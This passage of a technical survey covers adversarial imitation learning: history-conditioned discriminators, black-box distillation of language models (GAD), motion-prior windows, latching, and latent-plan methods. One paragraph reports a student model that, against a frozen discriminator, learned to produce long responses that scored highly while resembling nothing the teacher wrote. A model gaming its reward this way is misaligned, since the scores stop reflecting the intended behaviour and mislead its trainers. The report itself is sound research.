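In the three-step drive, rollouts find the right step. After a mirror check, the coin-tossing learner's completions have an average cost of −0.55 in the first table of this section. Changing lane moves the cost to −1.10 and keeping the lane moves it to 0, so the second action gets the credit or the blame. The first action gets neither, because the average is −0.55 whichever first action the learner takes. Rollouts take a lot of computation, though. With ten completions from each step, rewarding a single 1,000-step drive would require about five million simulated steps, and the simulator would have to restart from the middle of the drive.

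Finn and colleagues point out that first training the generator to predict the real data was crucial in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Recent work on language models still includes this step.

Judging steps and judging whole sequences differ less for text than for driving, because the state already contains all the earlier text. Matching how often each token follows each prefix is the same as matching the distribution of complete texts. A per-token discriminator and a whole-response discriminator therefore have the same optimum, and the choice between them depends on noise and compute.

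### A language model that imitates another

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model whose text they could collect but whose probabilities they could not see. They call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator reads a prompt and a full response and outputs one number. Instead of classifying each response separately, it compares the teacher's response $y_E$ with the student's response $y$ to the same prompt and minimizes

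$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_E) - D(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The student writes eight responses to each prompt. The reward for each response is its discriminator score minus the average of the eight scores, divided by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of prompt difficulty, but all tokens in a response still share one reward.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score under this loss is

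$$D^*(y) = \log \frac{p_E(y)}{p_\pi(y)} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant may depend on the prompt. The proof assumes finitely many responses, all with positive probability under both models. This is the same log-ratio as in the trajectory game, so the score again splits into a sum over tokens, and subtracting the group average removes the constant.

Chi and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts. Their baseline fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses, which is behavior cloning for text. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the answers to 500 held-out prompts against its own reference answers. A score of 50 means the two sets of answers earned equal grades, and the teacher scored 51.7.

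| Student | Before training | Behavior cloning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat cloning by 0.5 to 1.6 points on this test, and in nearly every comparison human raters preferred it more than half the time. The conditions were much more favorable than in the simulated control tasks. The discriminator had about 200,000 demonstrations instead of 50 and started from a trained language model, and responses had at most 1,536 tokens.

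The grades measure quality, not similarity to the teacher, and the largest student scored above the teacher. The cloned student was more similar to the teacher than the GAD student was on two measures. It shared more short word sequences with the teacher, and its responses were about as long, averaging 319 tokens compared with 329 for the teacher and 439 for the GAD student. On another test set, the averages were 149 tokens for the teacher, 151 after cloning and 263 after GAD. Length is a property of the whole response, so a perfect sequence-level discriminator would penalize this difference. Training must therefore have stopped well short of the optimum.

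GAD's results also depended on the loss, the discriminator's size and whether the discriminator kept training. With the ordinary classification loss that GAIL uses, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.9, only 0.4 above cloning. Using a discriminator more than twice the student's size lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator before training the student, the student learned within about 300 steps to produce responses of up to 1,300 tokens that the discriminator scored highly but that looked nothing like the teacher's.

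Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges, averaging over four test sets. They also tried drawing half of the discriminator's examples of student responses from earlier versions of the student.

| Student and judge | Behavior cloning | GAD | GAD with earlier responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
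| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD still beat cloning, by 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and the judge. Keeping earlier responses in the pool added another 1.0 to 2.0 points. These responses keep the discriminator from forgetting mistakes that the student has temporarily stopped making. They also change the target, because the best score now compares the teacher with a mixture of old and new students. If the student suddenly matched the teacher, the rewards would not become equal until the old responses had left the pool, which holds about 16 training steps' worth.

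*SODA* (2026), which proposes a rival method that uses fewer computing resources, claims that GAD is severely unstable and needs a prohibitive amount of memory. Chi and colleagues report that their training was stable over thousands of steps, although the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Ma and colleagues' measurements give some support to the claim of instability. In one run of 748 updates, GAD's discriminator fell below chance six times, meaning it scored the student's responses above the teacher's more often than not. With earlier responses in the mix, it fell below chance once.

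## What changes when the discriminator sees the history at every step?

A history-conditioned discriminator scores every action, as GAIL's does, but its input contains everything that happened before the action. The game is GAIL's game with the history $h$ in place of the state $s$. The best score compares how often the learner and the demonstrator reach that history and then take that action:

$$D^*(h,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(h,a)}{\rho_\pi(h,a) + \rho_{E}(h,a)}$$

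A drive of 1,000 steps then yields 1,000 scores, where a trajectory-level discriminator gives one.

### Equal histories mean equal trajectories

Two policies have the same occupancy measure over (history, action) pairs if and only if they produce every trajectory with the same probability, so scoring each step separately loses no information when the discriminator sees the history.

The proof rests on the fact that a history contains its own length. A history with $t$ past actions can occur only at step $t$, so the sum that defines its occupancy has a single term:

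$$\rho_\pi(h,a) = \gamma^t \Pr(h_t = h,\, a_t = a)$$

Two policies with equal occupancy measures therefore give every possible beginning of an episode the same probability. They also give every trajectory the same probability, because a trajectory is the last history of an episode together with the last action. Conversely, the probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that start that way, so equal trajectory distributions give equal occupancy measures. The same holds for episodes that never end, because the probabilities of all finite beginnings determine the distribution of infinite ones.

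The occupancy measure also determines the policy, since $\pi(a \mid h) = \rho_\pi(h,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(h,a')$ for every history that the policy reaches. Policies with memory therefore regain the one-to-one correspondence with occupancy measures that Ho and Ermon used for memoryless policies.

In the three-step drive, the learner that tosses a coin at each of the first two steps now gets these scores:

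| History, next action | Driver | Learner | $D^*$ | Cost $\log D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, check mirror | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Start, keep lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Checked, change lane | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Checked, keep lane | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Not checked, change lane | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Not checked, keep lane | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The discriminator gives the first action a neutral score and starts penalizing at the second, where the learner departs from the driver's rule. The objective is −3.02 for this learner and −3.76 for a perfect copy. The learner still needs its own memory to reach the minimum.

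The penalty does not stop at the second action, however. At the third step every car keeps its lane, but the history still contains the unchecked lane change, so the cost is again 0 and not −0.69. In general, the log-odds at step $t$ add up the evidence from all actions so far:

$$L_t = \log\frac{1-D^*(h_t,a_t)}{D^*(h_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k \le t} \log\frac{\pi_E(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi(a_k \mid h_k)}$$

After one unchecked lane change at step 400 of a 1,000-step drive, the remaining 600 scores are all bad, whatever the learner does next. The difference $L_t - L_{t-1}$ removes this effect and leaves only the term for the latest action, which is the same as that step's term in the trajectory score. In the three-step example, a drive with a check and a lane change has differences of 0, 0.69 and 0.

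Memorization remains a problem, as it is with a trajectory-level discriminator. A long history rarely occurs twice, so a network with enough capacity can recognize the recorded drives from their first few seconds and base all its later scores on that. Engineers therefore usually shorten or compress the history, and the guarantee then covers only the information they keep.

### A coin toss that a window cannot connect

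The most common shortcut is a fixed window of the last few steps. Suppose a person chooses left or right with equal probability at step 1, takes the same neutral action at steps 2 to 9, and repeats the first choice at step 10. The recorded state never changes. A learner that sees only the last few steps chooses at random at step 1 and again at step 10, so its two choices differ half of the time.

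A discriminator with a five-step window cannot detect this. For both the person and the learner, the window over steps 1 to 5 contains a fair coin toss and four neutral actions, the middle windows contain only neutral actions, and the window over steps 6 to 10 contains four neutral actions and a fair coin toss. The score is therefore one half everywhere, even if the discriminator also receives the step number. A learner that always makes the opposite choice at step 10 from its first choice passes as well. Every window shorter than ten steps fails in the same way, but a ten-step window succeeds.

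This is the Markov projection again, with the window as the state. The next window depends only on the current window, the action and the environment's response. So by Derman and Strauch's theorem, some learner that remembers nothing from before the window exactly matches the distribution of the person's windows at every step.

The learner can also pick up a habit that the person lacks. If the person tosses a new coin at step 10 but the learner repeats its own first choice, a short window cannot detect the difference. Matching windows guarantees matching trajectories only if neither the person nor the learner uses anything older than the window, or if the older events they use leave a trace in the recorded state. A lane change leaves a trace because the car is then in the other lane, but a glance at the mirror does not.

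Driving needs long windows. The highway recordings have ten steps a second, so a window must span 41 steps to include both a lane change and a mirror check four seconds earlier. Reaching back 15 seconds, as Lavallière and colleagues did with their video, would take 151 steps.

### Five ways to supply the past

| Discriminator's input | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full history as one long input | Nothing in the record | Input grows with the episode |
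| Fixed window of $k$ steps | Links longer than the window | Input grows with $k$ |
| Recurrent network | Events that its memory has overwritten | Must process steps in order |
| Transformer over the history | Events before its maximum input length | Comparisons grow with the square of the length |
| Compact summary | Everything the summary omits | Engineers must choose the summary |

A recurrent discriminator with enough memory and a transformer that reads the whole episode have the same optimum if each can represent any function of the full history. In practice they learn different things, because the recurrent network has to fit the past into a summary, while the transformer keeps every step available and learns which earlier steps matter for the current one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that longer windows take more computation and make the relevant observations harder to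 find, and that keeping only some of the frames can miss a brief contact with an object.

Measurements of this trade-off mostly concern the learner's window rather than the discriminator's. *IntentVLA* (2026) tested robot policies on tasks in which similar camera views call for different actions. At 30 frames a second, windows of 8, 16 and 24 frames gave average success rates of 39.9%, 45.8% and 43.7%. Simpler versions of the policy that received only four frames succeeded 10.4% of the time when those were the last four and 28.1% when they were spread evenly over the last 16. The paper recommends the shortest window that covers the event that resolves the ambiguity. *Temporal Forcing* (2026), which varied the length and spacing of the window on simulated robot tasks, also found that more history is not always better. A discriminator probably faces the same trade-off, made harder because engineers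 don't know in advance which event in a person's past matters.

### The reward so far as a summary

The running reward that Lazzati and Metelli add to the state is the clearest example of a compact summary, because they prove exactly what it preserves. If $g$ is the reward collected before step $t$, their policy is

$$\pi_r(a \mid s, g, t) = \frac{\Pr_E(s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, g_t = g)}{\Pr_E(s_t = s,\, g_t = g)}$$

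This is the memoryless rule of Derman and Strauch applied to an enlarged state $(s,g)$, where $g$ is the running reward. The theorem applies because the next value of $g$ depends only on the current $g$, state and action. The policy therefore visits every combination of state, running reward and action as often as the demonstrator does at every step. The total reward is the running reward before the last step plus the reward of the last step, so its distribution matches exactly.

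Lazzati and Metelli do not train a discriminator, but their argument also applies to one. A per-step discriminator that receives the state, step number, running reward and action outputs one half everywhere only if the learner and the demonstrator produce each combination of these inputs equally often. Their total rewards then have the same distribution. The learner, like the discriminator, must receive the running reward.

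Suppose each glance earns a reward of 1 in the example of the driver who glances at her navigation screen exactly once in ten steps. A learner that is given its total reward so far glances with probability 1/10 at the first step, 1/9 at the second if it has not glanced yet, and so on up to certainty at the tenth. Once it has glanced, it never glances again. This reproduces her trips exactly, whereas the memoryless learner glanced at least twice on 26% of trips.

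Rounding each reward to a multiple of $\theta$ keeps the summary small. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, up to $4^{19}$, or about 275 billion, different pasts can precede the last step, and a reward function can give each of them a different total. With $\theta = 0.01$, at most 2,001 totals are possible. When $1/\theta$ is a whole number, rounding changes each reward by at most $\theta/2$, and so changes the total over $H$ steps by at most $H\theta/2$. The policy matches the distribution of rounded totals exactly, so the error comes only from rounding the learner's and the demonstrator's totals, and is at most $H\theta$. In this example the bound is 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 20. Halving $\theta$ halves the bound and doubles the memory the policy needs.

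The guarantee covers only the totals of one known reward. In the three-step drive, let the reward be 1 for a lane change and 0 for everything else. The running reward before the second step is 0 on every drive, with or without a mirror check, so it does not help the learner. The learner's number of lane changes has the right distribution (none on half of the drives, one on the other half), but half of its lane changes still come without a mirror check.

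If a mirror check also earns 0.004, the exact running reward reveals the check, and the learner recovers the driver's rule. Rounding the reward to multiples of 0.01 removes the check's contribution, and the learner loses the rule again. A small error in total reward can therefore come with a large error in behavior. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of total reward is only 0.002, well below the bound of 0.03, but 25% of the learner's drives contain an unchecked lane change.

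This summary ranges from the state alone, if the reward is always zero, to the entire history, if every history has its own total reward. The choice of reward therefore also determines which of a person's habits the learner can copy.

### Taxi drivers and commuters in Shenzhen

*TrajGAIL*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, applies a discriminator with access to the full history to people's recorded decisions. It uses two datasets from Shenzhen, China, both from 2016. The first contains three months of location records from 17,877 taxis, taken about every 30 seconds, each with a flag for whether a passenger was on board. A trajectory is a period when the driver has no passenger and is looking for one. The second contains seven months of smart-card records from buses and subways.

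For the taxis, the state is a cell on a map grid and a five-minute interval of the day, along with traffic speed, traffic volume, demand and typical waiting time in the surrounding cells. At each step, the driver can move to one of eight neighboring cells, stay, or end the search. Searches last 11 steps on average, or 55 minutes, and more than 90% last fewer than 23 steps. For commuters, the state is also a place and a time, and the action is the choice of a bus or subway route.

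As evidence that drivers use the past, Zhang and colleagues plotted the directions one driver chose from a single cell at 10 a.m. These varied strongly with the cells the driver had visited before. Part of this variation may come from the taxi's heading, which the recorded state does not include. A driver who arrives from the south will often continue north.

Their method changes GAIL in two places. The policy chooses each action from the state and the history, and the discriminator scores each action given the state and the history. Both are transformers. The analysis starts from a *conditional occupancy measure*,

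$$\rho_\pi(s_t, a_t \mid h_{t-1}) = \gamma^t\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_{t-1})\, P(s_t \mid h_{t-1})$$

where $h_{t-1}$ contains all states and actions before the current state. Dividing by the sum over actions gives the policy back, so each measure belongs to one policy. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a GAIL-like game over histories. Training follows GAIL's loop, with TRPO for the policy and no entropy bonus.

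They compared four versions:

| Version | Network type | Past available to both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAIL | Convolutional | None |
| Fixed-history GAIL | Convolutional | The last $\ell$ steps |
| LSTM version | Long short-term memory (a recurrent network) | All steps, compressed |
| TrajGAIL | Transformer | All steps |

Three measures show how closely the generated trajectories match the recorded ones. *Trajectory sharing* is the fraction of route distance common to both sets. *Log-likelihood* is the average log-probability that the learned policy gives to people's trajectories in the 10% of the data reserved for testing. *Length difference* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of trajectory length. The Markov projection distorts trajectory length, as the policy that always stops at the third step showed.

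The transit results were:

| Measure | Plain GAIL | Last 9 steps | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory sharing (higher is better) | 64.58% | 74.04% | 73.90% | 76.25% |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −1.05 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Length difference (lower is better) | 6.16 | 3.42 | 3.62 | 2.55 |
| Seconds per training round | 2.30 | 4.02 | 13.09 | 3.56 |

Adding nine steps of history to plain GAIL raised shared distance by 9.5 points, and the transformer added another 2.2. Commuters make 1.1 transits per trip on average, and most trips have between one and four, so nine steps cover nearly every trip in full. The transformer's extra gain therefore probably comes from its architecture, not from a longer memory. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

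For the taxis, they trained on 50 randomly chosen drivers. The transformer shared 76.68% of route distance on average, with a log-likelihood of −1.21 and a length difference of 0.56. They report its advantage over the other versions only as ranges. If they calculated these as they did for transit, plain GAIL shared about 30% of route distance, with a log-likelihood near −4.5 and a length difference near 3.0, and the best of the other versions reached about 68%, −1.7 and 1.1. On these estimates, the gap between a memoryless and a history-based imitator is much wider for taxi drivers than for transit, because taxi drivers' searches involve many more decisions.

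Lengthening the fixed history from 1 step to 45 steadily improved all three measures on the taxi data, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers' decisions depend on all previous steps. This conclusion is less certain because fewer than 10% of searches last 23 steps or more, so extending the history beyond that point can help only a small minority of them.

We can't tell from the study how much of the improvement is due to the discriminator, because the policy and the discriminator gained memory together in every comparison. In theory both need it, but a policy with memory may also match the ordinary counts more easily in practice, which would improve all three measures even if the discriminator had no memory. A version with a transformer policy and a per-step discriminator would have separated the two effects. Behavior cloning with a transformer would have been another useful baseline,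 particularly for log-likelihood, which cloning maximizes directly.

In a different paper also named *TrajGAIL*, Choi, Kim and Yeo (2020) generate vehicle routes through a city as sequences of road links. They treat driving as a *partially observable* decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the model infers a substitute for it from the sequence of places visited so far. They chose this for the same reason as Zhang and colleagues: where a driver goes next depends on earlier positions as well as the current one.

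### Motion windows for animated characters and humanoid robots

Discriminators with short windows are common in character animation and humanoid robotics. The starting point is *AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021). It uses recordings of people's movement, which contain poses but not the muscle forces or motor commands behind them, so its discriminator scores a pair of consecutive states rather than a state and an action. The discriminator's input describes each state by the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet.

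The discriminator learns to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the simulated character, and a formula converts its output into a style reward between 0 and 1. A separate reward covers the task, such as walking to a target. The discriminator is meant only to make the movement look natural, not to capture the person's goals and plans.

Later systems often use a slightly longer input. The survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) reports that windows typically span two to eight frames. It credits short windows with making the method work on large, unsorted collections of movement, because nobody has to align the robot's movement in time with a particular recording. *CWI* (2026) uses two discriminators for a humanoid's legs, one for walking and one for squatting, each with a four-frame window. *ADP* (2026) replaces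 single transitions with windows, while *DAMP* (2026) still scores pairs of consecutive states.

These windows are very short compared with human memory. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid controller that was trained partly with an AMP reward and runs at 50 steps a second. At that rate, eight frames cover about a sixth of a second. That is enough to show accelerations and the rhythm of a foot landing, but not why a person started to walk.

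Researchers in this field often use longer windows to solve a training problem rather than to account for a demonstrator's memory. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) taught a small four-legged robot to leap, stand up and do a backflip from demonstrations in which a person carried the robot through the motion by hand. They worried about *mode collapse*, in which the robot repeats one safe fragment of the motion that earns a high reward. A discriminator that receives several consecutive observations can more easily reject a repeated fragment.

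They also warn that a longer window makes the discriminator stronger, so that it separates the robot from the demonstrations too easily and its reward stops distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. They consider the usual classification loss and AMP's loss unsuitable for longer windows, and use a Wasserstein loss instead, whose output keeps changing even when the robot's behavior is far from the demonstrations. This fits the earlier whole-trajectory calculation, where a difference of 0.01 nats per step added up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. At that rate, the actions in a five-step window contribute only 0.05 nats. CWI and ADP nevertheless combine windows with AMP's type of loss, so short windows seem manageable.

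Choosing a better state can do what a longer window cannot. In *PhysHSI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids to walk to a box, pick it up, carry it and put it down. Their discriminator scores short clips, but its input includes the box's position relative to the robot. This position indicates the phase of the task, so the discriminator can score whether the movement suits that phase. Wang and colleagues call this input crucial for long tasks. Like the extra bit that recorded whether the driver had just checked her mirror, it carries information about the past, because the box's position reflects what the robot did earlier.

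### Learners that repeat their last action

A well-documented objection to giving a model the history is that it encourages shortcuts. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for a minute, recorded at ten steps a second. She brakes for 600 steps and then releases the brake. The rule "do what I did one step ago" predicts 599 of the next 600 actions correctly, or 99.8%, without using the light. A behavior cloning model can reach a low error by learning this rule, but when it drives, it never pulls away after stopping.

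Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this *latching*. They list earlier driving studies, including the highway study by Kuefler and colleagues, in which learners with history repeated their steering, braking or acceleration. Other researchers call it the *copycat problem*. It is a type of *causal confusion*, an error in which a learner relies on something that accompanies a person's actions instead of what causes them.

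Swamy and colleagues explain latching with a small game. One of five options is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually picks it. The learner doesn't know, but after every choice it gets feedback that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the expert errs 10% of the time and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time. The learner picks option A at random, and the feedback is negative.

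Behavior cloning has trained only on the expert's episodes, in which a choice of A is strong evidence that A is correct. So the learner treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it:

$$\Pr(\text{A correct}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 0.025 \times 0.6} = 86\%$$

Here 0.025 is the probability that the expert picks A when another given option is correct. The right calculation leaves out the expert's probabilities, because the learner's choice carried no information about which option is correct, and gives $0.4/(0.4 + 4 \times 0.6) = 14\%$. If the learner picks A and gets negative feedback again, the cloned belief in A rises to 99%, while the correct belief falls to 10%. In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, such a learner could repeat its first random choice for 2,000 steps and succeed only one time in five, no better than chance. A learner that interpreted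 its own actions correctly matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

Adversarial imitation answers the objection by training on the learner's own episodes, or rollouts. A learner stuck on a wrong option repeats the same wrong choice in long runs. The expert hardly ever produces such runs, so a history-conditioned discriminator gives these runs the highest cost. Behavior cloning never tests the learner on such histories because they are missing from the demonstrations.

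Swamy and colleagues support this with a theorem about long episodes. It covers methods, including GAIL, that match rewards on the learner's rollouts, using functions of the history and action instead of the state and action. For these methods, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most the matching error that remains late in the episode. For behavior cloning, the bound adds up all errors from the beginning. The theorem requires that the history eventually reveals what the expert knew, and it does not count early mistakes. It therefore guarantees equal average performance in the long run, but not equal behavior.

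Their experiments on simulated robots compare behavior cloning with DAgger, a method that asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into. They don't test a discriminator. The expert knew the speed at which the robot should run, and the learner had to work it out. A five-step history made behavior cloning worse but caused no sharp decline for DAgger. The results support training on the learner's own rollouts, but the evidence for adversarial methods in particular is the theorem.

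Rollouts alone are not enough if the discriminator scores single steps. Suppose a person tosses a new coin at each of ten identical forks, while a latching learner tosses once and then repeats its first turn. Both go left half of the time at every fork, so a per-step discriminator scores both at one half, even though the learner makes the error that critics warn about. A discriminator that sees two consecutive steps can tell them apart. The driver who always turns left on the way to work also repeats her last action, but a learner imitating her should do the same. A discriminator that sees the history can reward repetition in one case and penalize it in the other, because it compares the learner with what the person does after each history.

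A discriminator that sees the history can also learn shortcuts. A person's steering changes smoothly, while a learner that draws each steering value at random around an average produces a jittery sequence. Any single value may look normal, but two in a row identify the learner. If its network and training are limited, the discriminator may tell the learner from the person by jitter alone and give almost no reward for checking the mirror until the learner steers smoothly.

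## Can a person's plan be modeled as a hidden variable?

A discriminator that receives the full history has to find the few past events that matter. If a single unrecorded variable $x$ explains why a person's actions depend on the past, the discriminator could receive $x$ instead. For a driver, $x$ might be her destination or the skill she is using at the moment. If her action depends only on the recorded state $s$ and $x$, and each new value of $x$ depends only on the state and the previous value of $x$, then she is memoryless in the enlarged state $(s,x)$. Each occupancy measure over $(s,x,a)$ belongs to only one memoryless policy, so a learner that matches her occupancy measure responds to each state and each value of $x$ as she does. To copy her behavior over a whole trip, the learner's $x$ must also change from step to step as hers does.

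Consider a driver who passes ten identical forks and keeps to one side. Here $x$ is a single bit, either work or home. The table compares her undiscounted counts per trip with those of a learner that ignores its bit and tosses a coin at every fork.

| Plan, action | Driver | Learner | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, turn left | 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Work, turn right | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Home, turn left | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
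| Home, turn right | 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |

If the discriminator doesn't receive the bit, the learner's counts equal the driver's and the score is one half. If it does, a learner that draws its bit once per trip can score one half everywhere only by turning the way the bit indicates, which reproduces the driver's trips exactly. A learner that draws a new bit at every fork and follows it also scores one half, because it has the same four counts as the driver, although it keeps switching sides. The discriminator can tell this learner from the driver if it also receives the previous value of the bit.

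The learner has access to its own bit because it sampled that bit, but the recordings don't contain the driver's bit. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle the driver's missing bit.

### One code per episode

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, leave the driver's bit out of the discriminator altogether. At the start of each episode, the learner draws a code $c$ from a fixed distribution and keeps it to the end. The discriminator still scores single state-action pairs. A second classifier, $Q$, guesses the code from a pair that the learner produced, and the learner earns an extra reward when the guess is right. The new term in the objective is

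$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid s,a)\big] + H(c)$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code. $L_I$ is a lower bound on the *mutual information* between code and behavior, which measures how much one reveals about the other. At the forks, the coin-tossing learner has $L_I = 0$, because its turns reveal nothing about its code. A learner that turns left on one code and right on the other has $L_I = 0.69$, the maximum. Both match the driver's ordinary counts, so the new term breaks the tie in favor of the learner that keeps to a plan.

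Li and colleagues tested this on people driving in a racing simulator. In one task, drivers overtook another car on the left or the right, giving 80 trajectories of 100 frames each. Plain GAIL learned to pass on the right and then swing suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which requires only that most state-action pairs match, not whole trajectories. With a two-valued code, the learner produced separate left and right passes. $Q$ assigned 81.9% of the human drivers' state-action pairs to the correct side, against 50% for guessing and 55.4% for a standard clustering method. Their learner also drove farther than plain GAIL before crashing (1,227 against 914), but that experiment used no code, so the gain came from their other changes to training.

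Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) independently arrived at the same term in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They wanted a policy whose actions are varied when the code is unknown and predictable when it is known. They mixed demonstrations from trained policies for several tasks and shuffled all the state-action pairs. With the term, a simulated two-legged walker learned to run forwards, run backwards and jump, with a different code for each. Without it, the walker jumped whatever the code was. A simulated arm learned to reach all four of its targets when the code had four separate values, but only two when the code was a continuous number.

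### What the code takes from the demonstrations

In both methods, the demonstrations enter the objective only through the discriminator, as counts of single state-action pairs. Two people with the same counts therefore produce the same objective and the same best learners. Someone who tosses a coin at every fork has the same counts as the driver who is going to work or going home, so the mutual-information term would teach the learner to keep to one side in both cases. The learner's consistency comes from that term, not from the recordings, and Hausman and colleagues had removed any evidence of consistency from their recordings by shuffling them.

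This preference helps when the person has a fixed plan and the learner has no other way to satisfy the mutual-information term. In the three-step drive, if the networks also receive the step number, two different learners can satisfy the term. The first behaves as the driver does, with one code for "check the mirror, then change lane" and the other for "keep the lane throughout". The second has one code for "check, then keep the lane" and the other for "change lane without checking". Both learners match her counts, and in both, every action reveals the code. The term therefore rules out the coin-tossing learner but not the one that never checks before changing lane.

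The code's distribution also matters, because Li and colleagues assume that it is known before training. Suppose that 90% of the driver's trips are to work, but the two codes are equally likely. If the learner matches her counts exactly, its code is easiest to recognize when it always turns left on one code and turns left 80% of the time on the other. It then turns left at all ten forks on 55% of trips and right at all ten on about one trip in 20 million. The driver does so on 90% and 10% of trips, respectively.

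The term can even create differences that aren't in the person's demonstrations. Hausman and colleagues trained the arm on demonstrations that all reached a single target in the same way. They gave it a two-valued code and thinned out the demonstrated pairs so the two values could separate more easily. The arm learned two routes to the target.

### Plans that change along the way

A driver who changes lanes, turns and parks follows several plans in one trip. Researchers often model these plans as *options*, skills that each have their own policy, and a higher-level policy chooses which one to use next. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) notes that options are much harder to learn than a single policy, because the learner has to fit several policies at once without knowing which one the demonstrator was using.

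Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, give the learner a new code at every step. Extending Li and colleagues' term directly would mean inferring each code from the whole trajectory, including the future, which the learner doesn't have while it is acting. They therefore use *directed information*, which conditions each code only on the past:

$$I(\tau \to c) = H(c) - \sum_t H\big(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t}\big)$$

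Here $\tau_{1:t}$ is the trajectory up to the state at step $t$. Leaving out the future also avoids a subtler error, in which a code comes to stand for an event the learner cannot control. If a code at the start of a trip stands for "a gap will open in the left lane", choosing that code will not make the gap open. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a similar mismatch in option learning without demonstrations, where the best assignment of options uses the whole trajectory but the agent has only its past when it acts.

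Before the adversarial training, Sharma and colleagues fit the codes on the demonstrations. One network chooses a code from the current state and the previous code, and another predicts the person's action from the state and the code. The order of steps in a demonstration can therefore influence the codes, although the discriminator scores single state-action pairs. But the network that chooses the codes receives no past actions. At identical forks, its inputs are the same whichever way the driver turned earlier, so the codes cannot represent her destination.

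On two simulated walking tasks, the method scored about the same as plain GAIL (3,662 against 3,623 on one, and 5,084 against 4,858 on the other). The demonstrators were trained policies, which probably left little for the codes to capture. The codes helped more on a task where a robot arm picks up and moves an object. Neither method could do this task until Sharma and colleagues added a penalty for deviating from the demonstrated actions. The average score was then −9.5 with codes and −12.1 without, with a spread of about 5 between episodes.

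*Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing et al., 2021) includes the hidden variable, called an option, in the comparison between learner and demonstrator. According to the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), the paper's method, Option-GAIL, matches the occupancy measure of the previous option, the state, the current option and the action. The algorithm alternates between inferring which options the demonstrator was using, given the current learner, and updating the learner to match the demonstrations with those options filled in. This is a form of *expectation-maximization* (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables.

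Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, warn that Option-GAIL may collapse into a single policy for the whole task, especially when the demonstrator's options are unlabeled. To keep the options distinct, they add directed information to the objective and estimate it with a recurrent network that takes the entire past as input, including actions.

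### IDIL: inferring intents and matching in turn

IDIL, by Seo and Unhelkar, follows the same scheme as Option-GAIL but without a discriminator. It models a person with a policy $\pi(a \mid s,x)$, which gives the probability of each action for a given state and intent, and intent dynamics $\zeta(x \mid s,x^-)$, which give the probability of each intent for a given state and previous intent $x^-$. The set of possible intents must be finite and known in advance.

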